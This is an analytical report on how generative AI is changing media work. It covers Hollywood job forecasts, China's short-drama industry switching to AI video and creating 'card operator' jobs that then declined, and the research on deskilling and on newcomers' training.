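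| Industry | Jobs in 2023 | Share disrupted by 2026 | Jobs disrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 21.4% | 118,500 |
| Games | 390,500 | 13.4% | 52,400 |
| Music and sound recording | 21,300 | 8.4% | 1,800 |

Other industries, such as broadcasting and publishing, account for the rest. The forecast mostly summarises what managers expected a year after ChatGPT came out, when many had barely used the technology. Only a quarter of the businesses already had a generative AI programme.

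A "disrupted" job also isn't necessarily a lost one. The Los Angeles Times (2024) says a job counts if AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant number of its tasks, so an editor who keeps the same job but no longer sorts footage might qualify. CVL Economics itself says the total doesn't necessarily mean 204,000 job losses, although elsewhere it calls the same jobs "displaced". The estimate is too low because it leaves out freelancers. It also omits any new jobs that AI creates, so it is a poor measure of the overall change in employment.

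Politano's count of more than 200,000 lost creative jobs doesn't confirm the CVL Economics forecast, because it starts in 2022, more than a year before the forecast, and includes losses from every cause. In the yearly index, film and video employment fell by about 9 percent between 2023 and 2025, less than half the share that CVL Economics expected AI to disrupt by 2026. That doesn't refute the forecast either, because many jobs could have changed without disappearing. Netflix's use of AI on hundreds of titles suggests that many jobs did change.

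The predictions for individual occupations are easier to check, at least roughly. About a third of the film and television managers expected job losses among 3D modellers, while 15 percent expected them among illustrators. On Upwork, illustration's share of job posts has recently fallen, while 3D modelling's has held steady. Freelance posts aren't the same as studio jobs, but this is a reason to doubt that managers could tell which artists were most at risk.

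### Layoffs blamed on AI, and new AI jobs

Employers' explanations can overstate or understate AI's role in job losses. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is reorganising around AI. A studio that is replacing artists with AI may say nothing, because audiences might object. Politano adds that media firms keep quiet because admitting that AI made something can weaken their copyright claim to it.

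The answers also depend on whom researchers ask. In late 2023, three quarters of the managers in CVL Economics' survey said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. Image generators were much weaker then, and few studios could have generated usable video. Two years later, only 6 percent of the game workers affected by layoffs said their employers had given AI as a reason. The questions and industries differ, and "consolidate" could mean merging two job titles, but the managers' figure is hard to believe as a measure of job losses.

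Journalists can also blame AI for job losses in official figures without showing that it caused them. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* reports that Los Angeles County lost 6,700 film and sound jobs in the year to May 2026 "as AI reshapes production". Its evidence includes a claim that AI tools can cut animation costs by up to 90 percent. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that AI had replaced any of the 6,700 people, many of whom may have worked on productions that moved elsewhere.

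To attribute a layoff to AI, we would need to know who or what does the work afterwards. If a studio dismisses two of its ten artists and then makes the same number of games with AI, AI has probably displaced them. If the studio cancels a game, it needs fewer artists whether or not it uses AI. AI can also lead to job losses without doing any of the work. One programmer told GDC that investors were moving their money into generative AI, which would leave less for making games.

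Some companies are also creating new jobs. *AI Supervisor Job*, an advertisement on the recruitment site ProductionBase, is for an "AI Workflow Producer" in London who would take a "strategic and creative lead". The two titles for one job suggest that employers haven't settled on what to call this work. ProductionBase also lists "AI Specialist" among its job roles, and Chinese studios have new titles such as "card operator".

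Nobody has a reliable count of these jobs, and some will go to producers or editors already on staff. A company needs only a few people to lead its use of AI, so it could create several of these jobs and still employ fewer artists.

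## What happened when China's short dramas switched to AI?

Short dramas are serials made for phones, usually in episodes of a minute or two. Chinese companies filmed them with actors at a frantic pace in 2025, but by early 2026 they were using AI to make nearly all the new ones. Actors and film crews lost much of their work within weeks. Studios also created new AI jobs, but one of the first, the "card operator", was disappearing from some companies by October.

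AI wasn't the only cause. The largest platform stopped guaranteeing funding for many live-action dramas in the same weeks that a much better video generator came out.

### The boom and how it ended

In 2025, the film-making town of Hengdian in eastern China was so crowded that actors on neighbouring sets could hear each other's lines, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). An actor there could earn 800 to 1,500 yuan (about $115 to $220) a day. *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026), from China's national radio broadcaster 央广网, reports that 4,016 short-drama crews started shooting in Hengdian that year, more than three times as many as in 2024.

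The work was exhausting. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*, Li Jun, a director in the inland city of Zhengzhou, describes crews working 14 to 16 hours a day. She remembers ambulances coming to the set three times in one afternoon.

Platform money kept this going. Hongguo, a short-drama app owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, supplied scripts and guaranteed many small producers 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per drama, plus a share of the revenue, according to ifeng's *红果收紧中小短剧保底补贴* (2026). Li Jun's productions typically cost about 300,000 yuan each, so the guarantee could cover most or all of the budget before release.

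In February 2026, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a model that generates fairly polished video for about 1 yuan a second. At that price, the footage for a 100-minute drama would cost about 24,000 yuan, even with four attempts at every shot. Soon afterwards, Hongguo began withdrawing its guarantees from many small and midsize live-action projects.

The effects were visible by mid-March. *China's Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma) includes a production manager's account of losing a job before his first day because the company had dropped live action. A studio complex in Xi'an that used to host seven or eight crews at once had two. Luo Haoyu, an actor who had been on set up to 28 days a month, worked 20 days in the three months after the Spring Festival, and his monthly income fell from about 20,000 yuan to 5,000.

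### Why the share of releases is misleading

The China Netcasting Services Association, the industry body, counted 128,000 new short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95 percent of them made with AI. In the second quarter, it counted 239,000, and AI's share fell to 64 percent.

In these figures, a drama that nobody watches counts the same as a hit. On 19 March, when AI dominated new releases, all ten dramas on Hongguo's most-watched list were live action, according to 乐, 吕 and 陈 (2026), in *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款*. By 20 July, only four were. AI dramas therefore did gain much of the audience, but several months after AI took over production. Most still attracted few viewers. Of about 222,000 AI dramas released in the first half of the year, 0.47 percent reached 100 million plays and 5.8 percent reached 10 million.

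The share of releases is an even poorer guide to working hours. Suppose 30 people shoot a live-action drama in three 12-hour days, or 1,080 hours, not counting the actors. An AI drama could take just as many hours. IT Times's *微信绿泡泡短剧入局* (2026) describes teams of eight or nine people who finish one in about 15 days, which is the same total if nine people work eight hours a day. But Qidian, the Wuxi studio, was making four or five dramas a day by June. If 50 people worked eight-hour days on them, each drama took about 90 hours.

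If 95 of every 100 releases are AI dramas, live action would account for 5 percent of the hours in the first case and 39 percent in the second. The actual share probably varies a lot between studios, so a 95 percent share of releases doesn't necessarily mean a 95 percent loss of work.

The apparent recovery in the second quarter is also doubtful, because the published figures imply very different amounts of live action:

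| Figure | Live-action releases it implies |
|---|---|
| Association, first quarter | About 6,000 in three months |
| Association, second quarter | About 86,000 in three months |
| Monthly count reported by 乐 and colleagues | 1,934 at the start of the year, 1,629 in June |
| Broadcasting regulator, January to August | At most 43,000 in eight months |

The regulator's figure comes from a press conference at which an official said more than 90 percent of 430,000 releases were AI-made, as reported in *广电总局：前8个月上线微短剧中AI剧超九成* (白, 2026). That leaves fewer than 43,000 that could be live-action, only half as many as the association's figures imply for the second quarter alone. The association may have started counting differently or included many older productions. Sixth Tone attributes part of the rebound to the return of shelved projects. Live-action filming may well have picked up, but it's very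 unlikely to have grown fourteenfold in three months.

### A live-action company and an AI studio

Zhoutu Culture, Li Jun's employer in Zhengzhou, had been making as many as 200 dramas a month. By July 2026, it was making about 30, and its full-time staff had fallen from more than 500 to about 200. Zhoutu closed its canteen, sold three luxury cars it had used as props, and moved more than 20,000 costumes to make room for an AI studio.

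The AI studio employs 50 people and makes six to eight dramas a month. Its founder, Wang Huan, says this is largely to "maintain a presence" in the market. He is trying to keep the remaining live-action staff in work with cheaper productions, such as remakes of proven hits and stories about quarrelling village families, which can cost less than 50,000 yuan to film. He thinks AI has the advantage in scenes such as immortals arguing in the sky.

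Zhoutu offered many of its directors a move to AI production. Li Jun says she could learn the job in a day or two, but it paid about 30 percent less. Ten or so directors around her had the same choice, and eight accepted. She refused because she enjoys working with actors, cameras and lights.

AI also reduced the number of people on Zhoutu's live-action sets. In one drama, the hero falls from the sky. The previous year, the crew would have hung the actor from wires and spent at least half a day on the scene. This time he lay face down on a table in front of a small green screen for less than 30 minutes, and AI made the sky around him. The drama kept its core crew of about 30 but lost around ten stunt and effects jobs, because the company either cut the scenes that needed those workers or used AI instead. The jobs lost where AI took over scenes are the clearest case of displacement in the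 short-drama industry's switch to AI.

Qidian grew while Zhoutu shrank. It opened its production base in Wuxi in April and hired more than 50 people within a month, nearly half of them recent graduates. According to Sixth Tone, its technical director, Chen Hao, had taught himself programming to automate repetitive effects work, and he produced the first version of the studio's Yudian platform in about a month. Former animators and lighting artists helped build it. Each stage of a drama still takes one or two people, but the goal is for every employee to be able to make a whole drama alone.

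At four or five dramas a day, Qidian would make about 100 in a month of 22 working days, half of Zhoutu's peak output with roughly a tenth of the staff. The comparison is rough because Qidian may have hired more people by June and its dramas may be shorter. It also leaves out the actors and other temporary workers that live-action dramas need, so the difference in total labour could be larger.

Some of Qidian's AI work didn't replace anyone. The studio had shelved an animated fantasy based on local clay figurines. The project would have taken three years and cost 8 to 10 million yuan, but with AI, Qidian finished it in two months for about 1 million. But the studio can't count on keeping the savings from its ordinary commissions. A project director says Qidian is trying to work faster so that it can "stay profitable even as prices keep falling".

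### The rise and decline of the card operator

Some studios that made early AI dramas hired card operators to do the repeated generation. In 2025, China's labour ministry added "generative AI animation producer" to its official list of occupations. Xinhua's *从“喊卡”到“抽卡”* (2026) describes the card operator as a specialised version of that job.

Working as a card operator gave some live-action workers a way to stay in the industry. Xu Yueying, whom Xinhua profiled, ran film sets for years before becoming one. So did Liu Kaixuan, who appears in People's Daily's *什么是“抽卡师”？* (2026). He had worried about AI a few months earlier but said things were now better. Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Calls for a New AI Crew* mentions two card operators from other fields, a graduate who had trained to restore ancient artefacts and another who had studied landscape design. A project team often had five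 or six card operators, according to 新浪财经's *执行导演转型当AI短剧抽卡师 帮AI短剧调试提示词成新职业* (2026).

China Entrepreneur's *AI短剧爆发式增长* (2026) found that ordinary card operators had a base salary of 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a month in the largest cities and 3,000 to 4,000 in smaller ones. Stories about high pay were misleading because the people said to earn 20,000 or 30,000 were directors who understood the whole production process.

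Ganggang Hao, a production company, moved its live-action teams into AI dramas in the spring, but they kept running into technical problems, such as characters changing between shots. In May, the company began hiring people to test AI models. Its first tester had built AI agents but had never worked on a short drama. Within two months, the company had a team of five.

When the testers solve a problem, they write down the steps for everyone else. They also turn methods that work into reusable "skills", which are instructions an AI tool can follow. The tool can then almost automatically fill in prompts that card operators used to write by hand. Tan Tao, who runs the team, told TMTPost's *招聘大拆解* (2026) that the company no longer needs card operators in the traditional sense. The company makes about 100 AI dramas a month.

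Someone still has to generate the footage and choose between versions, but other workers can do this as part of a broader job. IT Times reports that some teams have merged card drawing with editing. At Yuemo, a studio that generates footage for established film directors, one person handles everything from the artwork to the edited sequence. Its head, Long Yitong, thinks splitting the work between specialists was a mistake because information gets lost at every hand-off.

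The decline was far from complete by October. Xinhua and 新浪财经 were still describing strong demand for card operators in the same week that TMTPost reported the job was vanishing. Large studios with their own testers may have stopped using card operators first. Still, a job first reported as new work that AI had created for displaced film workers had started to disappear within months, because its most repetitive part was easy to automate.

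### The jobs that came next

TMTPost interviewed companies that were hiring for several newer posts. The table adds China Entrepreneur's figures for card operators:

| Post | Main work | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Card operator | Generates shots repeatedly and selects usable ones | 3,000–6,000 yuan base, about 7,000–8,000 with bonuses |
| Model tester | Finds out what AI models can do and solves production problems | 6,000–19,000 yuan in ten advertisements |
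| AI drama director | Directs the making of an AI drama | About 30,000 yuan at Ganggang Hao |
| AI producer | Tracks each person's time and spending on generation | No figure |
| AI art designer | Designs sets, props, costumes and characters | No figure |

The recruitment company Zhaopin says AI film jobs typically pay 8,000 to 20,000 yuan. Ordinary card operators earned much less, so this range may obscure a large pay gap between people who run a production and people who generate its shots.

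The AI producer's job exists because it is hard to see why some generated video takes more money to make, whereas on a film set most people can see why a shot needed another take. Suppose five people make similar amounts of footage in a week. Four spend about 5,000 yuan each on generation and the fifth spends 7,000. The producer has to work out whether the fifth person had harder scenes, chose the wrong model or used a bad workflow.

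Li Zhichao of Changxin Media says a few AI art designers now do work that used to take dozens of people, including set builders and costume makers. Changxin also no longer needs an assistant director to coordinate those departments. It finds the designers hard to recruit, which may raise their pay, but it needs few of them.

Official reports present the new hiring as evidence that AI creates work. Job advertisements for AI video editors were up 179 percent in June from a year earlier, while those for traditional editors rose 7 percent. But the number of added advertisements depends on how many there were to begin with. If there were 100 for AI editors a year earlier, a 179 percent increase would add 179, fewer than the roughly 300 full-time jobs that Zhoutu alone lost.

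Some people also left crews to set up on their own. Li Letong used to direct a team of more than 30 people. In February, he registered a one-person company, which makes AI dramas for a firm in Zhengzhou. The firm provides scripts, computing power and distribution, and has helped set up more than a hundred such companies. Its head says AI has created far more jobs than it has destroyed, but he profits from this arrangement. The owners of one-person companies work as contractors rather than employees, so they would have little protection if the orders stopped.

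### Was it AI or the funding cut?

A simple example shows how the two changes could reinforce each other. Suppose a live-action drama costs 300,000 yuan, an AI drama costs 100,000, and Hongguo guarantees 250,000 for live action only. The table shows how much other revenue the producer needs to break even:

| | Live action | AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the guarantee | 50,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Without the guarantee | 300,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

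Live action costs three times as much as AI but is the safer choice with the guarantee; otherwise, AI is much safer. These costs are close to real ones. A Xi'an producer told Ma that AI had cut the cost of an 80-episode series from more than 400,000 yuan to just over 100,000.

The loss of the guarantee would have hurt crews even if Seedance had never come out. One producer, whom ifeng gives the pseudonym Zhang Kuan, says his company stopped nearly all its live-action projects after losing the guarantee. But he then switched to AI dramas instead of closing, which he probably couldn't have done a year or two earlier. The funding cut therefore helps explain why filming stopped so suddenly, while AI let producers keep releasing dramas without film crews.

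Hongguo may also have cut the guarantees partly because AI gave it another source of dramas. But a person familiar with the decision told the business publication LatePost, whose report ifeng summarises, that small contractors were exploiting the system and keeping the difference between the guarantee and what they spent. DoNews's *红果短剧* (2026), a list of news summaries, says Hongguo cited the industry's growing maturity and kept guarantees for leading projects. Hongguo also planned to raise its total content budget by more than 40 percent in 2026, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain the cuts. AI could still have been a motive, especially as ByteDance owns both the platform and the model.

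The decline may have started before either change. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) cites Chinese media reports that live-action series fell by about 75 percent in the first quarter from a year earlier. If January normally provided a third of the quarter's dramas and was unaffected, even a complete stop in February and March would have cut the total by only 67 percent. January could have been unusually quiet in 2025, or some producers may have moved to AI earlier.

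A useful test would be whether producers who kept their guarantees also kept hiring full crews. If they did, the funding cut probably caused most of the loss of crew work at other producers. If they switched to AI anyway, its lower cost was enough to cause the switch without a funding cut.

### What happened when live-action money returned?

Hongguo's owner soon began investing in live action again. It announced a fund of 500 million yuan in April, and by May it had pledged 1.5 billion. Six major platforms together planned to invest at least 6 billion, and regulators funded higher-quality productions in 11 provinces.

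An actor in Hengdian told 央广网 that live-action work had been recovering since June. Some companies had tried AI and gone back to filming because they needed so many attempts to get usable shots that the savings disappeared. One company in Hangzhou films for five or six days, then spends 15 to 30 days adding AI-generated material. It says this saves nearly 60 percent of its effects and location costs.

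The recovery suggests that the funding cut caused some of the damage, but not all the old jobs are coming back. According to the DoNews column *红果短剧生死局* (2026), ByteDance's average live-action guarantee will be about 60 percent higher than in 2025, with up to 1.5 million yuan for a single drama. At that average, the same budget pays for about 37.5 percent fewer dramas. Better-funded productions may hire larger crews, but companies like Zhoutu relied on making many dramas. Wang Huan is reluctant to depend on platform money again: "If Hongguo stopped giving you money tomorrow, what would you do?"

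AI producers have the same problem. According to the DoNews column, Hongguo cut its payment for AI dramas from 30–100 yuan per 10,000 plays to 5–10 yuan. At 10 yuan, a drama that cost 100,000 yuan needs 100 million plays to break even, which fewer than one in 200 AI dramas reached in the first half of the year. Cheaper dramas need fewer plays, and some producers have other income. A producer quoted by 乐 and colleagues says the cost of AI footage has risen from 1,000 yuan a minute to 3,000 or even 5,000, but Zhang Kuan puts it as low as 500. Many of the new AI jobs may therefore be no more secure than the live-action jobs they replaced.

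### How far does the case apply elsewhere?

Short dramas were unusually easy to switch to AI. Li Jun's 100-minute drama cost about 200,000 yuan, or $29,000, and companies could plan, film and release a short drama in less than a month. A producer could therefore abandon live action between one drama and the next. A film studio that has spent years preparing a production and signed its cast would take much longer to switch.

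The quality viewers expect also matters. They watch short dramas on phones, often for fast plots and strong emotions, and may forgive a face that looks slightly oily. Chen Hao says complex effects for major films are still hard to hand over to AI because they need higher quality and stability. Even in short dramas, AI took over fantasy and spectacle more easily than family quarrels.

One company, Hongguo's owner, also dominated the market. It supplied the scripts, the funding, the audience and the leading video generator. By September, Hongguo had more than 200 million daily users, more than China's four leading long-form video services combined. A change in the owner's policy could stop shoots in several cities at once. Hollywood's studios and streaming companies compete with one another, so if one of them made a similar change, producers would still have other buyers.

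Cheap social media advertisements resemble short dramas more closely than films or prestige television do. They're short, clients can order them quickly, and many viewers scroll past without looking closely. A small agency that makes hundreds of them for one large client could lose its work almost as suddenly as Zhoutu did.

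## Are media workers losing skills?

Some media jobs now require less of one skill, such as drawing backgrounds, and more of another, such as judging which generated version to keep. It is much less clear whether workers' own abilities are fading. Most experiments that retest people after taking AI away have used puzzles, essays, maths or code rather than drawing or editing, and their results conflict. The risk looks greater for newcomers, because AI is taking over work that beginners used to learn from, but there is little evidence of how much skill they lose as a result.

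### Braverman and his critics

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the political economist Harry Braverman argued that managers make labour cheaper by separating planning from execution. Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that he started from the fact that an employer buys a person's time and then has to get as much work as possible out of it. Managers therefore want control over how people work. They break a skilled job into small, repetitive steps, keep the planning for themselves and give each worker a few steps. These take little training, so managers can pay less for them. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" did this systematically, by studying workers' movements and prescribing the best way to do each step.

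Suppose an illustrator spends 40 hours on a picture book at $50 an hour, for a total of $2,000. Designing the characters and composing the pages takes 10 hours, and colouring and tidying takes the other 30. A beginner could do the colouring and tidying for $20 an hour. If the publisher splits the job, it pays $500 for the design and $600 for the rest, saving $900 even though nobody works any faster. The illustrator loses three quarters of the work, and the beginner gets plenty of practice at colouring but none at composing pages.

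Critics replied that skill can shift or grow as well as disappear. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticized both Braverman's theory and the evidence for it. Studies that rated the skill of whole occupations generally found a modest rise. The two sides disagreed partly because Braverman's supporters looked at changes inside particular jobs, while many of their opponents looked at which jobs were growing. If a newspaper's page designers start filling in templates and the paper also hires two data journalists, the average skill of its staff may rise even though the designers' job has become simpler.

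Others objected that Braverman treated workers as passive. Andrew Friedman argued that managers often give workers some freedom, because strict control provokes resistance and wastes their ability to adapt. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers enjoyed making a game of beating their production quotas, which also suited management.

Some media workers find ways to resist. One professional painter in China uses AI partway through a picture but always paints some parts herself, such as the character's face. She says, "That's where I feel my identity still lives." She is one of 17 digital painters whom Meng, Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed every year starting in 2021 for *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025).

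### Do the jobs demand less skill?

Job advertisements, pay and records of the tasks people do can all help show whether media workers are losing skills. The tasks are the most direct evidence, and they have changed in different ways even among Chinese companies making AI films and dramas.

Ganggang Hao, the production company that hired people to test AI models, is close to what Braverman described. Tan Tao, who runs the testing team, asked TMTPost why every highly paid member of the production staff should spend time learning what one person could work out and tell them. When the company tries a new genre, the testers choose a model, try prompts and make samples. The production teams then use the same method to make dramas in bulk. Tan estimates that his team of five can solve about 70 percent of the problems the production teams bring them. The production staff therefore need to know less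 about how to get good results from a model.

Yuemo, which works for established film directors, instead gives one person the whole job. On the AI film *黑鸟* ("Black Bird"), the director specified only about 20 to 30 percent of the shots. Yuemo's staff, most of whom trained in art or film, worked out the rest, including the light, the weather and how the shots connect. Their job requires a much wider range of skills than a card operator's, though perhaps less depth in each than a specialist editor or illustrator has.

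Because both companies generate video with AI, much of the difference between them comes from how managers divide the work. This supports Braverman's view that management decides whether a job loses skill, but it also means that AI doesn't have to make jobs less skilled.

Job advertisements are hard to interpret. TMTPost found ten for people to test or evaluate AI video models, and most asked for either no particular experience or one to three years. The work may not need much skill, or employers may know that hardly anyone has used such models for longer than that.

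Average requirements in job advertisements can also mislead. If a studio stops advertising junior posts, the average experience it asks for rises, even though no job has become more demanding. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses more than 188 million American job advertisements, from January 2021 to June 2025, to separate changes in which jobs are advertised from changes in what employers ask of people in the same job. A study of media work would need to make the same distinction.

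Pay is the least reliable of the three measures. One games artist told Meng and colleagues that she used to finish one concept drawing a week, which made her among the fastest in her company. By 2025 she could make three a day with AI but her salary had barely changed, so in a five-day week her employer was getting 15 times as many drawings for about the same money. The lower price per drawing doesn't mean that each one takes less skill, just as lower rates for post-editing don't mean that the work is easy.

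### Does ability fade when AI does the work?

To test whether media workers are losing skills, researchers need to take away their AI tools and compare their results with their own earlier results or with those of people who never had the tools.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how people think creatively on their own after using AI. In the first, 460 people had two minutes per object to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tyre. For three objects, some saw a list of ideas from GPT-4o, some saw a list of thinking strategies, and the rest had no help. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone tackled another object alone. People who had seen ready-made ideas did about as well as those who had never had help. Those who had seen the strategies came up with ideas that were less original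 and more alike.

In the second experiment, 640 participants looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some got the answer from AI and some got hints. When everyone later worked alone, those who had received hints scored 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had never had help, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points.

Coaching did more harm than ready-made ideas, which is surprising because many people recommend coaching. This may be because participants were still trying to apply a half-learned method, which could lower their scores for a few minutes without damaging an ability built up over years. The experiments lasted only 10 to 12 minutes, so they can't show what happens to a copywriter who uses AI every day.

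*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) covers a longer period but only 61 college students. Those who used ChatGPT did better on creative tasks for five days. When they had to work without it, on day seven and again on day 30, their performance fell back to its starting level. This means that they lost the help but kept their original ability, though the paper presents it as a warning about people's long-term creativity. Their ideas also remained more alike after they stopped using ChatGPT, which is more worrying.

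For writing, the results depend on how people use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some with access to AI and some without. Those with access did better on unaided tests straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use AI, so these two groups may have differed from the start. The experiment was also about learning a subject, which students can do without becoming better writers.

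Other experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading comprehension then did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, although its follow-up came immediately and covered the same task. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people improved more if they had kept reasoning for themselves while AI was available. The effect may therefore depend largely on whether people keep practising the skill. Editors might keep their skills if they use the time saved to try more cuts, but lose them if they just approve the assistant's cut.

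#### Evidence from programming and medicine

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with access to AI knew the library less well afterwards than those without it. The study had 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026). The result probably applies fairly well to learning complicated software, such as a compositing program, where a beginner has to understand why an operation works. It is little evidence of whether AI weakens an editor's sense of timing.

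The best-known evidence on whether experienced workers lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Before clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. After the introduction, doctors working without the AI found them in 22.4 percent. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) gives the number of examinations as 795 before and 648 after.

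*Brainrot* describes the study as randomised, but the other two papers class it as observational. Something else that changed over the same period could therefore explain part of the fall. The result is most relevant to media jobs that involve looking for faults. Someone who checks continuity with software that highlights most mismatches may look less carefully when the software is off. Drawing and pacing are less like this work because they also involve making something.

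#### What workers say about their own skills

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers who used AI and asked how much effort they put into developing their skills compared with before. Writers who saw AI as a rival tended to report more effort.

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that treating AI as a collaborator comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration". Writers with a more collaborative attitude reported slightly more effort on cognitive skills and no clear difference on other skills, and nobody tested how well any of them could write. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed AI users over three rounds of questions, similarly treats changes in people's confidence as evidence of skill erosion, although people can also become less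 confident because they have learned how easy it is to miss a mistake.

### From producing to validating

Rajpal argues that AI could cost freelancers their old skills and then their new work as well. The argument goes like this:

1. Clients use AI for routine work that they used to buy from freelancers.
2. The results contain faults, so clients pay freelancers a lower rate to check and correct them.
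3. Freelancers build their skills mainly through paid work, so they get less practice at writing, designing or coding.
4. AI improves until clients no longer need people to make the corrections.
5. The freelancers have by then neither kept their old craft nor learned a new one that they can sell.

This position paper makes a case rather than reporting a study. Its evidence that work is shifting to correction comes from translation, research on software development, and Rajpal's interviews with freelancers, which were still unpublished. The paper infers the loss of skill from the loss of practice. Its prediction that correction work will disappear is based on progress in AI agents.

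The first half of the argument is more convincing. *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Creativity* (2023) had already described a general shift from production to "critical integration", in which people assess AI's output and fit it into their work. But Rajpal calls correction "low-skill repair" while also saying that catching fluent mistakes takes real skill. If the work is that demanding, people who do it for years should learn from it, even if clients underpay them for what they know.

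#### How freelancers learn with AI

*Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how freelancers learn. The researchers surveyed 71 freelancers recruited on Upwork and interviewed 20 of them. About 30 percent said they worked on their skills every day, and another 30 percent every week. Seventy percent used AI tools to learn, for example by asking for a plan that broke a new skill into small steps. The freelancers were more enthusiastic about self-paced courses and practical projects than about AI tools, because AI's advice was often generic and they had to check it.

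Imteyaz and colleagues describe a shift from learning as growth to learning as survival. One interviewee was still trying to master Google's advertising system when TikTok's came along, followed by others. A freelancer in that position may learn a little about many tools without becoming good at any of them. People also acquire "invisible competencies", skills they can't easily prove to clients. For example, an illustrator who has learned animation from a chatbot has no certificate to show clients and no former employer who can vouch for the skill.

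This supports Rajpal's claim that freelancers have little time for in-depth learning, but it doesn't show that their skills are declining. Twenty-five comments mentioned over-reliance on AI or fading skills, while 30 mentioned learning and skill development. The study included only people who had used AI to learn at some point, and only five of the 71 participants worked mainly in design or other creative work.

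#### Checking takes skill too

Expertise still affects what people get from AI. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists and members of the public used the same image generator. The artists copied pictures more accurately and produced more varied ideas. Image generators have improved since then, so the gap may have narrowed, particularly for copying.

Wang Zheng graduated in advertising and art design in 2026 and already leads a small team at Qidian, the AI-video studio in Wuxi. He told Sixth Tone that "the training I received still helps" because it taught him visual logic and developed his taste. The people who review whole productions at the studio usually have more experience in film, animation or advertising. A reviewer who looks at dozens of shots a day has to know what is wrong with each one and what to ask for instead.

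Software is starting to do some of this judging. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 12 graphic designers at a company introducing AI that evaluates designs. The AI could save time, but its assessments sometimes conflicted with the designers' own. This gives Rajpal's prediction a plausible mechanism. The prediction seems most likely to hold for mistakes that are easy to define, such as an unwanted logo or text that runs off the page. AI judges have a poor record on individual videos, which suggests that people will keep doing other kinds of checking for longer.

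### Can newcomers still learn the trade?

A Bangladeshi freelancer told Hasan that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can now make one in 15 minutes or less. At those speeds, making 50 logos would once have given a designer 150 to 250 days of practice, but would now give less than two days.

*Dream machine* calls the wider problem the "Apprenticeship Gap". Junior animators become senior ones by drawing the frames between the main poses, cleaning up rough storyboards and making variations of existing designs. If studios give this work to AI but keep their senior staff, they may not notice a problem until those people retire. The essay predicts a serious shortage of experienced animators and art directors by 2035. It also says Aardman, Larian, Games Workshop and Jagex have deliberately kept junior roles that AI could partly replace.

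The essay makes an argument about careers but gives no figures on how many junior jobs have disappeared. American employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs exposed to AI, but hiring figures don't measure what those who are hired are learning.

*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) gives more detail, though about software engineering. Senior engineers said they had learned through minor tasks that AI has since taken over. One remembered doing a lot of "development grunt work" without complaint. Employers had never planned these tasks as training, so they had little reason to protect them. The same is probably true of sorting footage or resizing advertisements. But successful people may overrate how much they learned from such chores, some of which surely taught them very little.

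Some evidence from design suggests that it has become harder for beginners to enter the field. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes an online market where designers competed in contests. After an AI system entered the market, it took over the simple contests and many lower-tier designers left, while higher-tier designers stayed in the more complex contests. Lower-tier designers aren't necessarily beginners, but a beginner who needed simple contests to build a portfolio would have lost that opportunity.

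#### New ways in

AI also lets some people skip parts of the traditional career path. Chinese film directors traditionally started as assistants and learned how a production worked before running one. TMTPost reports that many young AI creators now direct without this training. Li Zhichao of Changxin Media says they often haven't made anything as long as a feature or dealt with official approval and distribution. He wants to pair them with an experienced supervisor, but he finds that job very hard to fill. AI may have sped up Wang's promotion, and Wang tries his own projects while footage generates.

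Employers could build new entry-level jobs around checking AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines this for outsourced customer service, where newcomers would start by supervising and correcting AI and later evaluate its quality or design its conversations. It leaves open whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer juniors. In a video studio, a junior might choose the best of five generated shots, explain the choice and then hear which one a senior editor would have picked and why. Without the editor's explanation, the junior might learn very little even after seeing thousands of shots.

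AI could also give some of the feedback. *Artly* (2026) describes a tool that comments on digital artists' work instead of making pictures for them. Most of the artists who tried it thought it helped them learn without overriding their style, but the study didn't test whether their art improved.

### The study that would decide it

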